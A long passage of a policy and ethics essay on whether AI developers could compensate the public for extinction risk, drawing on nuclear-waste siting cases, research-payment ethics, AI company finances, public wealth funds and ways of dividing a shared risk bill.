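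Suppose a project will kill several people, and a computer has put their names in a sealed box. If officials open the box and read the names, those people will refuse every offer and the project will fail the test. If the box stays closed, everyone may accept a modest payment and the project will pass. The project would kill the same people either way. The method can even favor a project that kills a thousand unknown people over one that kills a single known person.

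Broome concludes that money is a poor measure of the loss when someone dies, not that a life is infinitely valuable or that every deadly project is wrong. If economists measured compensation in roses, no number of roses would make up for any major loss, and although money is a better measure, no amount of it makes up for death.

The objection applies to the separate 1 percent risks. Everyone can be sure that about 82 million people will die, and those people would accept $100,000 only because they don't know they will be among the dead. With the shared risk, either everyone will die or nobody will, and there is a 99 percent chance that nobody will. The developer knows no more than the public about whether anyone will die, so it is not taking advantage of people who are certain to die but don't know it.

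Broome adds that using people's ignorance is also wrong when further research could remove it. Whether an AI system would turn against people may depend on facts about the system that researchers could discover before its release. A developer that paid everyone $100,000 and skipped the tests would be buying their acceptance while leaving them ignorant of what the tests could have shown. A fair offer would come after the research, so that the price could reflect the results.

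In his later lecture *How to value a person's life*, Broome (2022) argues that the badness of a risk is proportional to its probability, apart from questions of fairness. A 1 percent chance of 8.2 billion deaths would then be as bad as 82 million certain deaths. But this measure counts only people's wellbeing, not any further value the human species may have. Broome grants that it "may not capture all the badness of human extinction," so the price could be higher.

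### When no death is likely

Ex post contractualists, who give full weight to a harm that someone is almost certain to suffer, would normally forbid the separate risks at any price, because millions of people would die. With the shared risk, however, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody dies. Endörfer accepts that ex post contractualists may discount a harm in such cases by how unlikely it is, though they disagree about how to do this.

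In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran shows how much this discount matters. A hundred million people each face a 0.005 percent risk of a fatal disease, and society can either protect them all with a pill or cure one man, Arthur, who is already dying. If the risks are independent, about 5,000 people will die without the pill, and ex post contractualists can choose to protect the group. If the risks are linked, so that either all 100 million will die or none will, each person's complaint shrinks by 99.995 percent. Arthur's complaint is then stronger than any of theirs, and because contractualists don't add complaints together, they should save him. Without the pill, the expected number of deaths from the disease is 5,000 in both cases.

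The same reasoning gives strange results for AI. If everyone alive faced an independent one-in-a-billion risk of death, about eight people would die on average, and at least one death would be nearly certain. An ex post contractualist would normally forbid imposing these risks, however much people were paid. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would cause 8,200 deaths on average. But if a life is valued at $10 million, paying each person $10 might answer their complaint, once it is discounted by the low probability of extinction. The contractualist could therefore permit the extinction risk for $10 a person while forbidding the independent risks, which have a thousandth of the expected deaths.

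This counts heavily against using the theory alone to decide about extinction. Curran acknowledges this difficulty with the example of a volcano that has a 0.05 percent chance of destroying a city of 10 million. Most people think a government should make the city safe even if the money could save one dying patient elsewhere. Curran suggests that contractualists could judge a whole program of disaster prevention instead of each project. Over many volcanoes and floods, the program can be expected to save someone, and that person's complaint then counts in full.

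Curran does not think this defense works for catastrophic risks such as rogue AI, because nobody can reasonably expect efforts against them to save a life. It might work if developers repeatedly took large risks, because extinction would eventually become likely. But it would fail for small risks. If each model had a one in a million chance of causing extinction, developers would have to build about 4.6 million models before extinction became 99 percent likely.

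Contractualists could instead allow people's small complaints to add up. Curran (2025) argues that a leading case for spending on the distant future depends on this kind of addition. But a theory that let complaints add up without limit could no longer explain why it is wrong to kill one person to spare millions a slight discomfort.

They could also say that the theory covers only what people owe one another, and that the value of humanity's future is a separate reason to forbid a risk. Paying each person would then answer only the individual complaints. A developer could pay everyone a total of $82 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and still have no answer to the objection that it was risking humanity's future.

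## Whether money wins valid acceptance, especially from poorer people

Even if a payment could resolve each person's complaint, people might refuse it, or accept it for reasons that give their acceptance little moral weight. For decades, governments and companies have offered money to communities near nuclear plants and waste sites. Some people turned against a project after hearing the offer, while some towns came to depend on the money and asked for more reactors.

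### A Swiss village and its nuclear waste

In the early 1990s the Swiss nuclear industry was looking for a place to bury low- and medium-level radioactive waste. One candidate was a mountain near Wolfenschiessen, a village of about 2,000 people in the canton of Nidwalden. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee had interviewers ask 305 residents whether they would accept the site in their community. The interviewers then repeated the question, adding that every resident would receive between about $2,200 and $6,500 a year.

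Support fell from 50.8 percent to 24.6 percent when people were offered money, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), which summarizes the 1997 paper *The Cost of Price Incentives*. In a separate survey of 206 residents, it fell from 41.0 percent to 27.4 percent. The size of the offer made no difference, and when interviewers raised it to as much as $8,700, only one person who had refused the first offer changed their mind.

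Frey and Oberholzer-Gee think the money crowded out people's sense of civic duty. Suppose a resident would want $5,000 a year to put up with the danger, but feels that helping to solve a national problem is worth $6,000 a year. That resident would accept the site without payment. If an offer of $3,000 a year makes the resident see the decision as a sale and stop feeling that duty, they would refuse, because the offer is less than the $5,000 they want for the danger.

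Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013) doubts that the result would hold with real money. It also suggests that people may take an offer as a sign of danger, or refuse because accepting would make them look greedy. Another problem is that the same people answered both questions, so some may have treated the second as an invitation to reconsider.

Wolfenschiessen later voted on a real offer. Under a 1994 agreement described by Année politique suisse, the village government, not individuals, would receive 3.5 million francs a year for 40 years, or about 1,750 francs per resident each year. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg* reports that 63 percent of voters agreed to host the company that would build the repository. Nobody knows how they would have voted without the money, but the result is evidence against any general rule that offering money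 reduces support.

The repository failed anyway, because the canton also had to approve it. In June 1995, 52.5 percent of the canton's voters voted against it. In 2002, 57.5 percent rejected even a test gallery, although the village was again in favor, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agreement had promised the canton's electricity company free power worth about 3.5 million francs a year, or only about 100 francs per resident. Voters elsewhere in the canton, who would have gained much less than the villagers, outvoted them.

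Nearly 80 percent of the canton's voters opposed the site in a later vote, but by then a change in Swiss law had taken away their veto (World Nuclear News' *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant*). Switzerland now plans to build a repository in the north of the country. In September 2026 the energy minister, Albert Rösti, promised the region compensation. He expects a popular vote around 2030 (Corriere del Ticino's *Albert Rösti promette compensazioni per il deposito di scorie radioattive* (2026)).

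### What larger surveys found

In *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018) asked 6,568 German households how they would vote on a new overhead power line in their neighborhood. Each household received one randomly assigned version of the question. Without payment, 66.8 percent were in favor. When the community would receive between 100 and 500 euros per household each year, 65.5 percent were in favor, which is not a significant difference. When the household itself would receive the money, 62.6 percent were in favor.

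That drop of about four percentage points is much smaller than the 26 points in the first Swiss survey, and it was no longer significant once Simora and colleagues left out people in cities, where a new line is unlikely. Among people who voted against the line after an offer, 37 percent had taken the offer as a bad sign, while only 10 percent said it was too low.

Studies of whether payments make people more willing to accept nuclear waste nearby have had mixed results. *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022), a randomized experiment, found that payments could reduce free riding, in which people want nuclear power but refuse to live near its waste. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990), a survey of 1,001 people in the state, found that annual payments did not significantly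 reduce opposition. Opposition depended more on how serious people thought the risk to future generations was and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to manage the site safely.

Payments from AI developers would probably crowd out less civic duty, since a private company's new model is not a shared national problem in the way that existing waste is. But people would learn a lot about the danger from the offer. At the usual value of $10 million a life, a developer that paid everyone $100,000 would be admitting to a risk of death of about 1 percent. Someone who opposed the project after learning this would be responding sensibly to new information.

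### Japanese towns that asked for more reactors

Japan passed three laws in 1974 that subsidize local governments for accepting power plants. *Hooked on Nuclear Power* (Onitsuka, 2012) reports that in 1978 Ōkuma, one of the two towns that shared the Fukushima Daiichi site, got 88.5 percent of its tax revenue from the plant. By 1979 the town's budget was more than 26 times its 1965 size.

The subsidies were largest for about five years after construction began and fell to a quarter of that level once a plant was running. Property tax revenue from the plant also shrank. By then the towns had built sports centers and spas that were expensive to run. Futaba, the other town at the site, was short of money by the 1990s, and in 1991 its assembly invited the operator, TEPCO, to build two more reactors. The town withdrew the invitation after learning in 2002 that TEPCO had hidden problems at the plant,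 but the town and TEPCO were planning the reactors again before the 2011 disaster. The Japanese call this dependence *genpatsu izon-shō*, nuclear power plant addiction.

Local officials had accepted the first reactors before residents knew about them. The assemblies of Ōkuma and Futaba decided in 1961 to invite a plant, and residents found out two years later. When landowners in two nearby towns refused to sell land for a second plant, the prefecture's governor offered 100 million yen in "special sympathy payments." The national government also rewarded cooperative officials. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plant Siting* describes an annual ceremony, started in the early 1980s, that honored people who had helped find sites.

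Dependence can also silence people who have doubts. The town of Ohi received about 2.5 billion yen ($32 million) in subsidies in the year to March 2010. After Fukushima, a pro-nuclear politician in the area told Eco-Business (*Japanese town's dependence on nuclear plant hushes criticism*) that the town had recruited its plant "somewhat knowing the risks," but that its dependence had grown and "it's a society where we can't easily speak up."

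The dependence was not always so severe. According to *The Deep Economic Relationship Between Japan’s Nuclear Power Industry and Regional Communities*, towns with three or four reactors gained more control over their finances from the late 1990s and began to support other industries. But Futaba's request for more reactors is poor evidence that its residents thought the risk was worth taking, because the earlier payments had left the town with bills it seemed able to pay only by hosting another reactor.

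### Offers that are too good and offers that are too low

Critics of paying poor people to take risks often treat two complaints as one. Undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it distorts a person's judgment about a risk. Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position, which can happen even when they accept the deal and benefit from it. The distinction matters because raising the payment makes the deal fairer but also more tempting.

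*Unduly Induce Us, Please*, published by Bioethics Today, summarizes the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel's argument that undue inducement is rarely a problem in medical research. An offer is an undue inducement only if it is highly attractive, undermines the person's judgment and leads them to take serious risks with their fundamental interests. Emanuel thinks the ethical problem lies entirely in the risk. Paying someone $10,000 for a blood sample may overwhelm their judgment but does them no harm, while it is wrong to pay someone $50 to take a drug that is likely to destroy their liver, even if they decide calmly. Ethics boards are supposed to reject studies with unreasonable risks, so if they do their job, no approved study can unduly induce anyone.

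Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research*, likewise find incentives unproblematic in the vast majority of medical studies, though they also ask whether payment can compromise a person's dignity. Members of ethics boards seem more worried, and *Money, Coercion, and Undue Inducement* describes their concern that payment could make consent less than voluntary.

Emanuel's argument does little to help AI developers, because it depends on an independent board having already found the risk reasonable, and no such board has approved a risk of human extinction. It is hard to imagine a board approving a study that exposed healthy volunteers to a 1 percent chance of death just because the pay was good. On Emanuel's reasoning, someone would first have to judge whether the danger from AI was acceptable, and the public's willingness to take money could not replace that judgment.

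The philosopher Alan Wertheimer gave the best-known account of exploitation that benefits both sides. Suppose a motorist is stuck in a snowstorm and a tow-truck driver who usually charges $100 demands $1,000. The motorist agrees, and is much better off than if the truck had never come. Wertheimer would still call the deal exploitative, even if the motorist's judgment is sound, because the driver charges an unfair price, far above what a competitive market would allow.

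Wertheimer also distinguished whether a deal is exploitative from whether the law should forbid it. For example, a ban on high towing fees would leave motorists stranded in the snow if it kept tow trucks off the road during storms.

### Experiments on payment and judgment

In *Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation* (2021), Scott Halpern and colleagues tested for undue inducement by randomly varying how much they offered people to join two real medical trials. In a trial of ways to quit smoking, about 22 percent joined for no payment, 36 percent for $200 and 47 percent for $500. In a trial that encouraged hospital patients to walk more, payments of $100 or $300 made no clear difference to how many joined.

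Halpern and colleagues found no evidence in either trial that people offered more money gave less attention to how risky the trial seemed to them, which we would expect if large payments blinded people to danger. They also found no evidence that the payments drew in poorer people disproportionately. This is unusually good evidence, because the choices and the money were real. But the trials were fairly safe, and the payments were small compared with what a developer might owe for a 1 percent risk of death.

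The economist Sandro Ambuehl studied how payment affects what people choose to learn. In the larger of two experiments, 671 people were offered either $3 or $30 to eat insects. Before deciding, they could watch a video with reasons to eat insects or one with reasons not to. People offered $30 chose the encouraging video more often than those offered $3.

Ambuehl shows in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* (2024) that this apparent self-deception can be rational. When the payment is $30 instead of $3, someone who wrongly refuses loses more, so it makes more sense to look for a reason to say yes. A substantial minority of participants made bad decisions, but higher payments did not worsen those decisions in a way that would justify allowing the activity while capping the pay.

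A large payment for AI risk might therefore lead many people to look for reassurance, and developers would have a strong incentive to supply it. People who ate the insects soon found out whether they regretted it, and others could learn from their experience, but no one could learn that way from an extinction. The experiments suggest that the payment itself may harm people's judgment less than one-sided information does, so a fair offer would need to include an independent account of the danger.

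### Why poverty lowers the price

The minimum payment a person would take to bear a risk, called their willingness to accept (WTA), is lower for poorer people because money does more for them. An extra $1,000 could pay for medicine or a child's schooling in a household that lives on $2,000 a year, while a household that lives on $80,000 might hardly notice it. A poor person can therefore ask for far less than a rich person to face the same danger, even if both fear death equally.

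Suppose a rich person earns $80,000 a year and would accept a 1 percent risk of death for $100,000. If the price of a risk rises in proportion to income, a poor person who earns $2,000 a year would accept it for $2,500. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, the rich person would accept $1,000 and the poor person $25.

A World Bank memo from December 1991 shows where this reasoning can lead. Lawrence Summers, then the bank's chief economist, signed it, though his aide Lant Pritchett later said he had drafted it. The memo called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable." It measured the cost of pollution by the earnings that sick and dying people would lose, which are smallest where wages are lowest. It also said that people worry less about a tiny increase in the risk of a cancer that comes in old age if they live in a country where many children die before they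 are five. After the memo leaked and caused an outcry, Summers said it was meant ironically.

Suppose a waste plant exposes 10,000 neighbors to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Compensating them would cost $10 million in a rich town and $250,000 in a poor one. A company could move the plant from the rich town to the poor one, pay everyone there $50, which is twice what they would accept, and still save $9.5 million. One person would die on average in either town, so the move would shift the risk to poorer people without reducing it.

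The memo did not propose paying anyone, and without payment the move could pass the Kaldor-Hicks test while making the poor worse off. Even with payment, the company would keep about 97 percent of the gain. Yet the deal might meet Wertheimer's standard, because in a competitive market other poor towns could offer to take the plant for $30 and push the price down. People who still object to the $50 deal probably object to the poverty that makes it attractive, and a fairer price for waste would do little to change that poverty.

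The memo's hardest argument to dismiss is its last, that the moral objections to trading in pollution could be turned against nearly every World Bank proposal for freer trade. Factories already move to poor countries because people there will work for less, and some of that work is dangerous. Someone who accepts this trade but rejects the waste plant needs to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the factory's workers consented and the plant's neighbors may not have.

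### Equal payments and payments scaled to income

The choice between equal and income-scaled payments is clearest in a case with only two people, one rich and one poor, who each face a 1 percent risk of death.

| Rule | Rich person receives | Poor person receives | Total cost | Compared with what they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled to income | $100,000 | $2,500 | $102,500 | Both receive exactly enough |
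| Equal, for the same total | $51,250 | $51,250 | $102,500 | The rich person is $48,750 short and the poor person $48,750 ahead |
| Equal, at the rich person's price | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | The rich person receives exactly enough and the poor person is $97,500 ahead |
| Equal, at the poor person's price | $2,500 | $2,500 | $5,000 | The rich person is $97,500 short and the poor person receives exactly enough |

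Scaling payments to income is the cheapest way to give each person full compensation by their own standards, and it cuts the worldwide cost for a 1 percent risk from $820 trillion to about $139 trillion. But a poor person then receives a fortieth as much as a rich person for the same chance of losing everything. That may be defensible if the payment is for a loss of welfare, but if it is for violating a right not to be put in danger, as McCarthy's theory holds, it is hard to see why the right should be worth less in a poor country.

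Official methods are inconsistent about this. American agencies count a janitor and a banker in Chicago equally, but the World Health Organization group's scaling counts a banker in Nairobi for much less than either.

Equal payments seem fairer when everyone faces the same danger, provided the payments are high enough. If everyone received the poor person's price, the payments would be equal but too low to satisfy the rich person. Paying everyone the rich person's price would satisfy both and transfer a great deal of wealth to the poor, but it would almost double the cost in this example. The cost would rise much further in a world with many more poor people than rich ones.

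### Buying the cheapest votes

Everyone bears the risk of extinction, so developers can't move it to a poor country the way a company can move a waste plant, and no town can undercut another by offering to take it for less. If developers needed everyone's agreement, they would have to pay enough for rich people to accept, as well as poor people.

That protection disappears if a majority is enough, because a uniform payment would in effect let the developer buy permission from the people who ask for the least. Suppose six of ten voters are poor and would accept a 1 percent risk for $2,500, while the other four would want $100,000. A developer promises everyone $3,000 if the vote passes, and wins six to four. It pays $30,000, while compensating all ten people fully would have cost $415,000. The poor voters gain by their own standards, but their acceptance also exposes the other four, who each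 receive $97,000 less than they would want for taking the risk.

Paying for individual signatures would be worse. If one signature has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether a project goes ahead, signing adds only a millionth of the project's risk. Even someone who wanted $100,000 to accept the whole risk would lose only about 10 cents by signing, so a $1 payment would be tempting. A developer could collect a billion signatures from people who all hoped the project would fail. This would work on rich people too, but a dollar matters more to poor people.

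A vote would be more informative if, as in Wolfenschiessen, the payment depended on the overall result and not on how each person voted. Officials could also require a majority in each income group. In the ten-person world, the developer would then have to raise its offer until more than half of the rich accepted it. But this rule would let the rich veto a technology from which, as Bostrom notes, the poor may have more to gain.

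Defenders of payment have a strong reply to the worry that it exploits the poor. If the developer is going ahead anyway, not paying someone who earns $2,000 leaves that person in the same danger without the $2,500. Concern about exploitation would then be a reason to raise the payment rather than withhold it.

The reply works only if the money doesn't help the developer get permission. If the offer persuades voters to allow a project they would otherwise have stopped, the danger is no longer one they would have borne anyway. A government could keep payment separate from approval by paying people for risks already imposed on them, without asking them to approve anything in return.

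Regular payments could still create the dependence that Onitsuka describes in Japan. An equal payment of $100,000, spread over ten years, would give the poor person $10,000 a year on top of an income of $2,000. If the payments ended when developers stopped imposing the risk, that person would lose five-sixths of their income by voting to end it. Paying the whole sum at the start would avoid this, because the money would already be theirs.

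## Who would pay, who would receive, and what payment would do to the risk

If a life is valued at $10 million, developers would owe Americans $34 trillion for a 1 percent risk of death. Worldwide, they would owe $139 trillion if payments rose with national income and $820 trillion if everyone received the same amount.

### What developers could afford

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). Anthropic took in $17 billion in its latest reported quarter, or $68 billion a year at that pace, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At those rates, paying Americans for a 1 percent risk would take about 288 years of the two companies' combined revenue. Neither company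 makes a profit. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in that quarter, and OpenAI reportedly expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year.

Their shares are worth far more. Anthropic ended its first day of trading at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and its share price in early December implies a value of about $2.2 trillion. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) valued OpenAI at $850 billion in June. Senator Sanders's proposed fund would hold half the stock of the largest American AI companies. That half is worth an estimated $7 trillion, which implies a total of $14 trillion.

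The last column of the table gives the highest risk of death for which each of these sums could compensate Americans if nobody else received any money.

| Source of money | Amount | Per American | Per person worldwide | Highest risk covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of revenue at both companies | $118 billion | $347 | $14 | 1 in 29,000 |
| OpenAI's balance sheet | $130 billion | $382 | $16 | 1 in 26,000 |
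| All shares in both companies | $3 trillion | $8,800 | $366 | 1 in 1,100 |
| All shares in the largest American AI companies | $14 trillion | $41,000 | $1,700 | 1 in 240 |

The companies could hand over less than their shares are now worth. Investors pay for expected profits, and they presumably don't expect the companies to be billed for extinction risk. If a law imposed such a bill, the shares would lose much of their value before anyone could distribute them.

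Revenue growth could make the payments more affordable. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the two companies' combined revenue rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If it tripled every year, it would pass $34 trillion in a little over five years. But $34 trillion is nearly 30 percent of world output in 2025, and OpenAI's revenue has barely grown for two months. The danger could also arrive before the companies earn enough to pay.

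Soares would have developers stop if they couldn't pay, but the price wouldn't stop every project. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would cost a developer $82 billion, about what Anthropic raised when it went public. If the chance were 1 percent, no developer could pay, so the bill would work as a ban and nobody would receive anything.

Weil argues that making developers pay for harm wouldn't hold back worthwhile AI, because if the benefits exceed the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to cover the cost. This argument holds only if developers can collect most of the benefits. Suppose a system would be worth $50 trillion to Americans and expose them to a 1 percent risk. The benefits exceed the $34 trillion bill, but a developer that could collect only $5 trillion from customers would have to abandon the project. A government could make up the difference by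 taxing everyone who benefits, but then the public would be paying for much of its own compensation.

### When everyone receives money at once

The 10,000 workers in the hazard-pay example spend their $1,000 on things that other people produce. The money comes from their employer's owners or customers, who then have less to spend and mostly don't share the danger. When a risk falls on everyone, nobody outside it can fund the payments. If governments created $820 trillion and gave each person $100,000, the world would have no more houses, doctors or food than before. People would bid against one another for the same goods, and prices would rise until the money bought very little.

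Paying people from general taxation has the same problem, though less obviously. Suppose a government pays three people $12,000 each for bearing a risk. They earn $40,000, $80,000 and $240,000, and a 10 percent tax on their incomes raises the $36,000.

| Income | Payment | Tax | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| $80,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| $240,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 | −$12,000 |

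The richest person in the group pays $12,000 to face the same risk as the others, even if that person has nothing to do with AI. There may be good reasons to redistribute income this way, but the group as a whole receives nothing for bearing the risk.

To compensate the public as a whole, the people imposing the risk have to give up resources they would otherwise have used. Anthropic is due to spend $70 billion on computing over 12 months. If it canceled that spending, other people could use the electricity, engineers and construction workers. The savings would be worth about $206 per American, enough to pay for a risk of about 1 in 49,000.

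Giving people shares doesn't avoid this limit. One person can sell a share in an AI company and buy a car. But if eight billion people tried to sell at once, the price would collapse, because too few buyers would be willing to give up their own cars and houses.

A small country can save enough to make such payments. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, describes Norway's oil fund, which holds more than $390,000 per citizen, nearly four times the payment for a 1 percent risk. Norway could save this much because it sold oil to the rest of the world. A country that sold AI abroad might compensate its own people in the same way, but its foreign customers would also bear the extinction risk. Humanity as a whole could not fund payments this way because it has no outside customers.

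### Public stakes, dividends and levies

The Sanders bill is the most detailed of the 2026 plans for giving the public part of the AI industry. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The fund could not sell the stock, so it would depend on dividends. To pay everyone in the country about $1,000 a year, it would need $350 billion a year. Since the fund would own only half the shares, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in total dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies aren't currently profitable, so people might wait years for the full $1,000.

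*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes a seven-member commission that would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. Unlike hazard pay for an unavoidable risk, the bill would give Americans some power to refuse a danger. If the commission could stop a reckless training run, that might well be worth more to people than the dividend.

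Other plans are vaguer. President Trump has also talked about giving the public a share of the industry, but Stan found in June that no legal mechanism for this existed. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, describes reported talks about a stake that would be worth $42.5 billion at OpenAI's June valuation, or $125 per American. OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's policy ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory." In August, the British member of parliament Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

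Supporters of these funds mostly talk about wealth and jobs. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* presents public ownership as a response to income shifting from workers to the owners of machines. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds that AI depends on the labor and creativity of the people whose work trained it. Displaced workers and unpaid creators would have these claims even if AI were safe. A claim to hazard pay rests on exposure to risk, so people who lose nothing to AI economically would have one too.

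A levy could raise money sooner than dividends. Ten percent of Anthropic's $70 billion in computing costs would come to $7 billion, or about $21 per American. Ten percent of both companies' revenue would come to $11.8 billion, or about $35 per American. But neither levy would measure danger well. Two companies that used the same amount of computing could owe the same sum even if one had tested its model for months and the other hadn't tested it at all. A levy on revenue would also miss a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

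### Promises of future profit

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output. It would owe 1 percent of any profits between that level and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of anything higher. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion:

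(1% × $2.412 trillion) + (20% × $2.32 trillion) ≈ $488 billion

That would be about $49 per person per year if shared among ten billion people. Under the clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues call an ex ante commitment, the promise would come in advance, but people would receive money only after living through the danger, and only if the technology succeeded.

The paper does give that danger as one reason for sharing the profits, since "humanity at large will have borne the risk." But the donation, like Sanders's dividend, would be no larger if the company had been reckless.

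People might hope to sell their share of the promise today. The paper's illustration assumes that a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of earning such profits by 2060, and it discounts future money by 10 percent a year. On those assumptions, the promise was worth less than $1 billion in total, or at most about 12 cents for each person now alive. It would probably be worth more today, after several years of rapid growth. But O'Keefe and colleagues rely on the low expected cost to argue that directors, who owe a duty to the company, could lawfully sign. A promise valuable enough to compensate the public would be harder to defend on those grounds.

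The table compares these plans with Soares's proposal.

| Plan | What determines the payment | When people receive it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apocalypse insurance (Soares) | The risk | Before the danger | Everyone at risk |
| Sanders bill | The value of AI companies | Once the companies pay dividends | People in the United States |
| Public Wealth Fund (OpenAI) | Investment returns | Once there are returns | Citizens |
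| Levy on computing or revenue | Spending or sales | Possibly before the danger | Whomever the government chooses |
| Windfall Clause | Profits compared with world output | After extreme success | Humanity broadly |

### Dividing the bill when a rival would have gone ahead

Suppose two companies, A and B, together impose a 5 percent risk of extinction. The risk would be 4 percent if only A stopped and 3 percent if only B stopped. If each life is valued at $10 million, the companies together owe each person $500,000.

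Company A might offer to pay only for the difference it makes to the risk, which is one percentage point, or $100,000 per person. By the same reasoning, Company B would owe $200,000 for two points. If a regulator accepted both offers, each person would receive $300,000 instead of the $500,000 owed for the full 5 percent risk. If either company alone would have imposed the full 5 percent, neither would pay anything, because removing one would not lower the risk. The same reasoning would excuse two hunters who each fatally shot the same man, since either shot alone would have killed him.

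The Shapley value, a method economists use to share joint costs, avoids this gap. Each company pays for the risk it would add if the companies started one after another, averaged over every possible order.

| Order | Risk added by A | Risk added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A starts first | 3 points | 2 points |
| B starts first | 1 point | 4 points |
| Average | 2 points | 3 points |

A would pay each person $200,000 and B would pay $300,000, which together cover the full bill.

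The rule for dividing the bill can also affect whether the companies go ahead. Suppose A's system would produce benefits worth $150,000 per person and B's would produce $250,000, and each company could collect all the benefits its system produced. The total of $400,000 is less than the $500,000 cost of the danger, and neither system would be worth its risk alone, so it would be best if both companies stopped. If each paid only for the difference it made, both would make a profit and continue. Under the averaging method, A would lose money and stop. B would then owe $400,000 for the 4 percent risk it imposed alone, so it would stop too.

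A's excuse is still partly true, since the risk would fall by only one percentage point if A alone stopped. If B operates in a country that charges nothing, a charge on A might drive A out of business and leave everyone with a 4 percent risk and no payment.

The method also requires more guesswork than a single estimate of the total risk, because a regulator has to estimate what would happen without each company. Weil describes how a company might publish enough about its technology for others to catch up, which could push the leading developers to release products carelessly. Courts could not plausibly hold that company liable for a rival's accident. A regulator could in principle charge it for the added danger, but would have to predict how its rivals would react.

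### Charges that reward safety and fees that work as licenses

A charge can improve safety even if it is far below full compensation. Suppose a developer could halve a 1 percent risk for $10 billion, and a government charged it a thousandth of the American bill, or $34 billion for each percentage point of risk. Halving the risk would save the developer $17 billion in charges, leaving it $7 billion ahead. A flat fee of $34 billion would give it no such incentive, because it would owe the same amount however much risk it took.

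A government could realistically build a scheme on this smaller scale. It would charge more for riskier systems, collect the money before training or release, and send everyone an equal share. The scheme might make AI considerably safer, but each American would receive only $100 for a 1 percent risk of death, which would be hard to call compensation.

Extinction Bounties also says the full bill is far too large to impose. It argues that much smaller fines would deter people, because anyone able to build a frontier model has other good career options. But it acknowledges that a group with enough money might treat a single $1 million fine as the price of several more months of secret work. It therefore proposes allowing repeated fines, in the extreme case $1 million per person per day. For a team of 100, that would be $36.5 billion a year, which few backers would tolerate. Repeated fines could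 stop the work, but whoever exposed it would receive the money.

### People and governments that depend on the money

Giving people all their hazard pay at the start would keep them from depending on further payments. Dividends can't work that way, because they continue year after year and depend on the value of the companies. If a safety rule reduced that value by 20 percent, each person's $1,000 dividend would fall to $800. A family of four would lose $800 a year, and would probably notice that sooner than a small improvement in its safety. The Japanese town of Futaba asked for more reactors when its nuclear income shrank, which suggests how strong this dependence can become.

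Governments could become dependent too, since the same 20 percent fall would reduce the value of Sanders's fund by $1.4 trillion. Abdullahi reports that OpenAI's possible gift of a 5 percent stake raised concerns about regulatory conflicts, and Zuckerman suspects that AI companies may want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, respond that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. A public owner could use its votes to demand more caution, as Sanders intends, but it would lose money whenever caution made the companies less valuable.

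A charge based on risk has this conflict too, because a treasury that relied on the revenue would lose it if developers became safer or stopped. Sending the money directly to people would keep it out of the government's budget, and a separate agency whose funding didn't depend on the charge could estimate the risk. These measures would reduce the pressure on regulators but not remove it, because voters would still have a financial interest in the payments.

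### Payment and approval across borders

If Sanders's fund shared its $350 billion a year with everyone at risk of extinction, not only Americans, each person would receive about $43 instead of $1,000. American voters would probably resist that. O'Keefe and colleagues see the ability to send money abroad as a primary advantage of a private promise over most taxes.

Foreign governments could try to collect the money themselves. Weil warns that a court judgment may be hard to enforce against a developer with few assets in the country where people were hurt, and suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. Developers might also move to places with weaker rules. The Sanders bill tries to stop companies from moving offshore to avoid its tax, but an American law can do little about developers that started in other countries.

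A government could demand payment in advance by threatening to exclude developers from its market, but a developer would leave rather than pay more than it expected to earn there. If developers made $1 billion a year in a country, they would pay at most that much each year to stay. That would be $100 per person in a country of 10 million people, but only $10 per person in a country of 100 million. People in poor, populous countries would therefore receive the least for the same danger.

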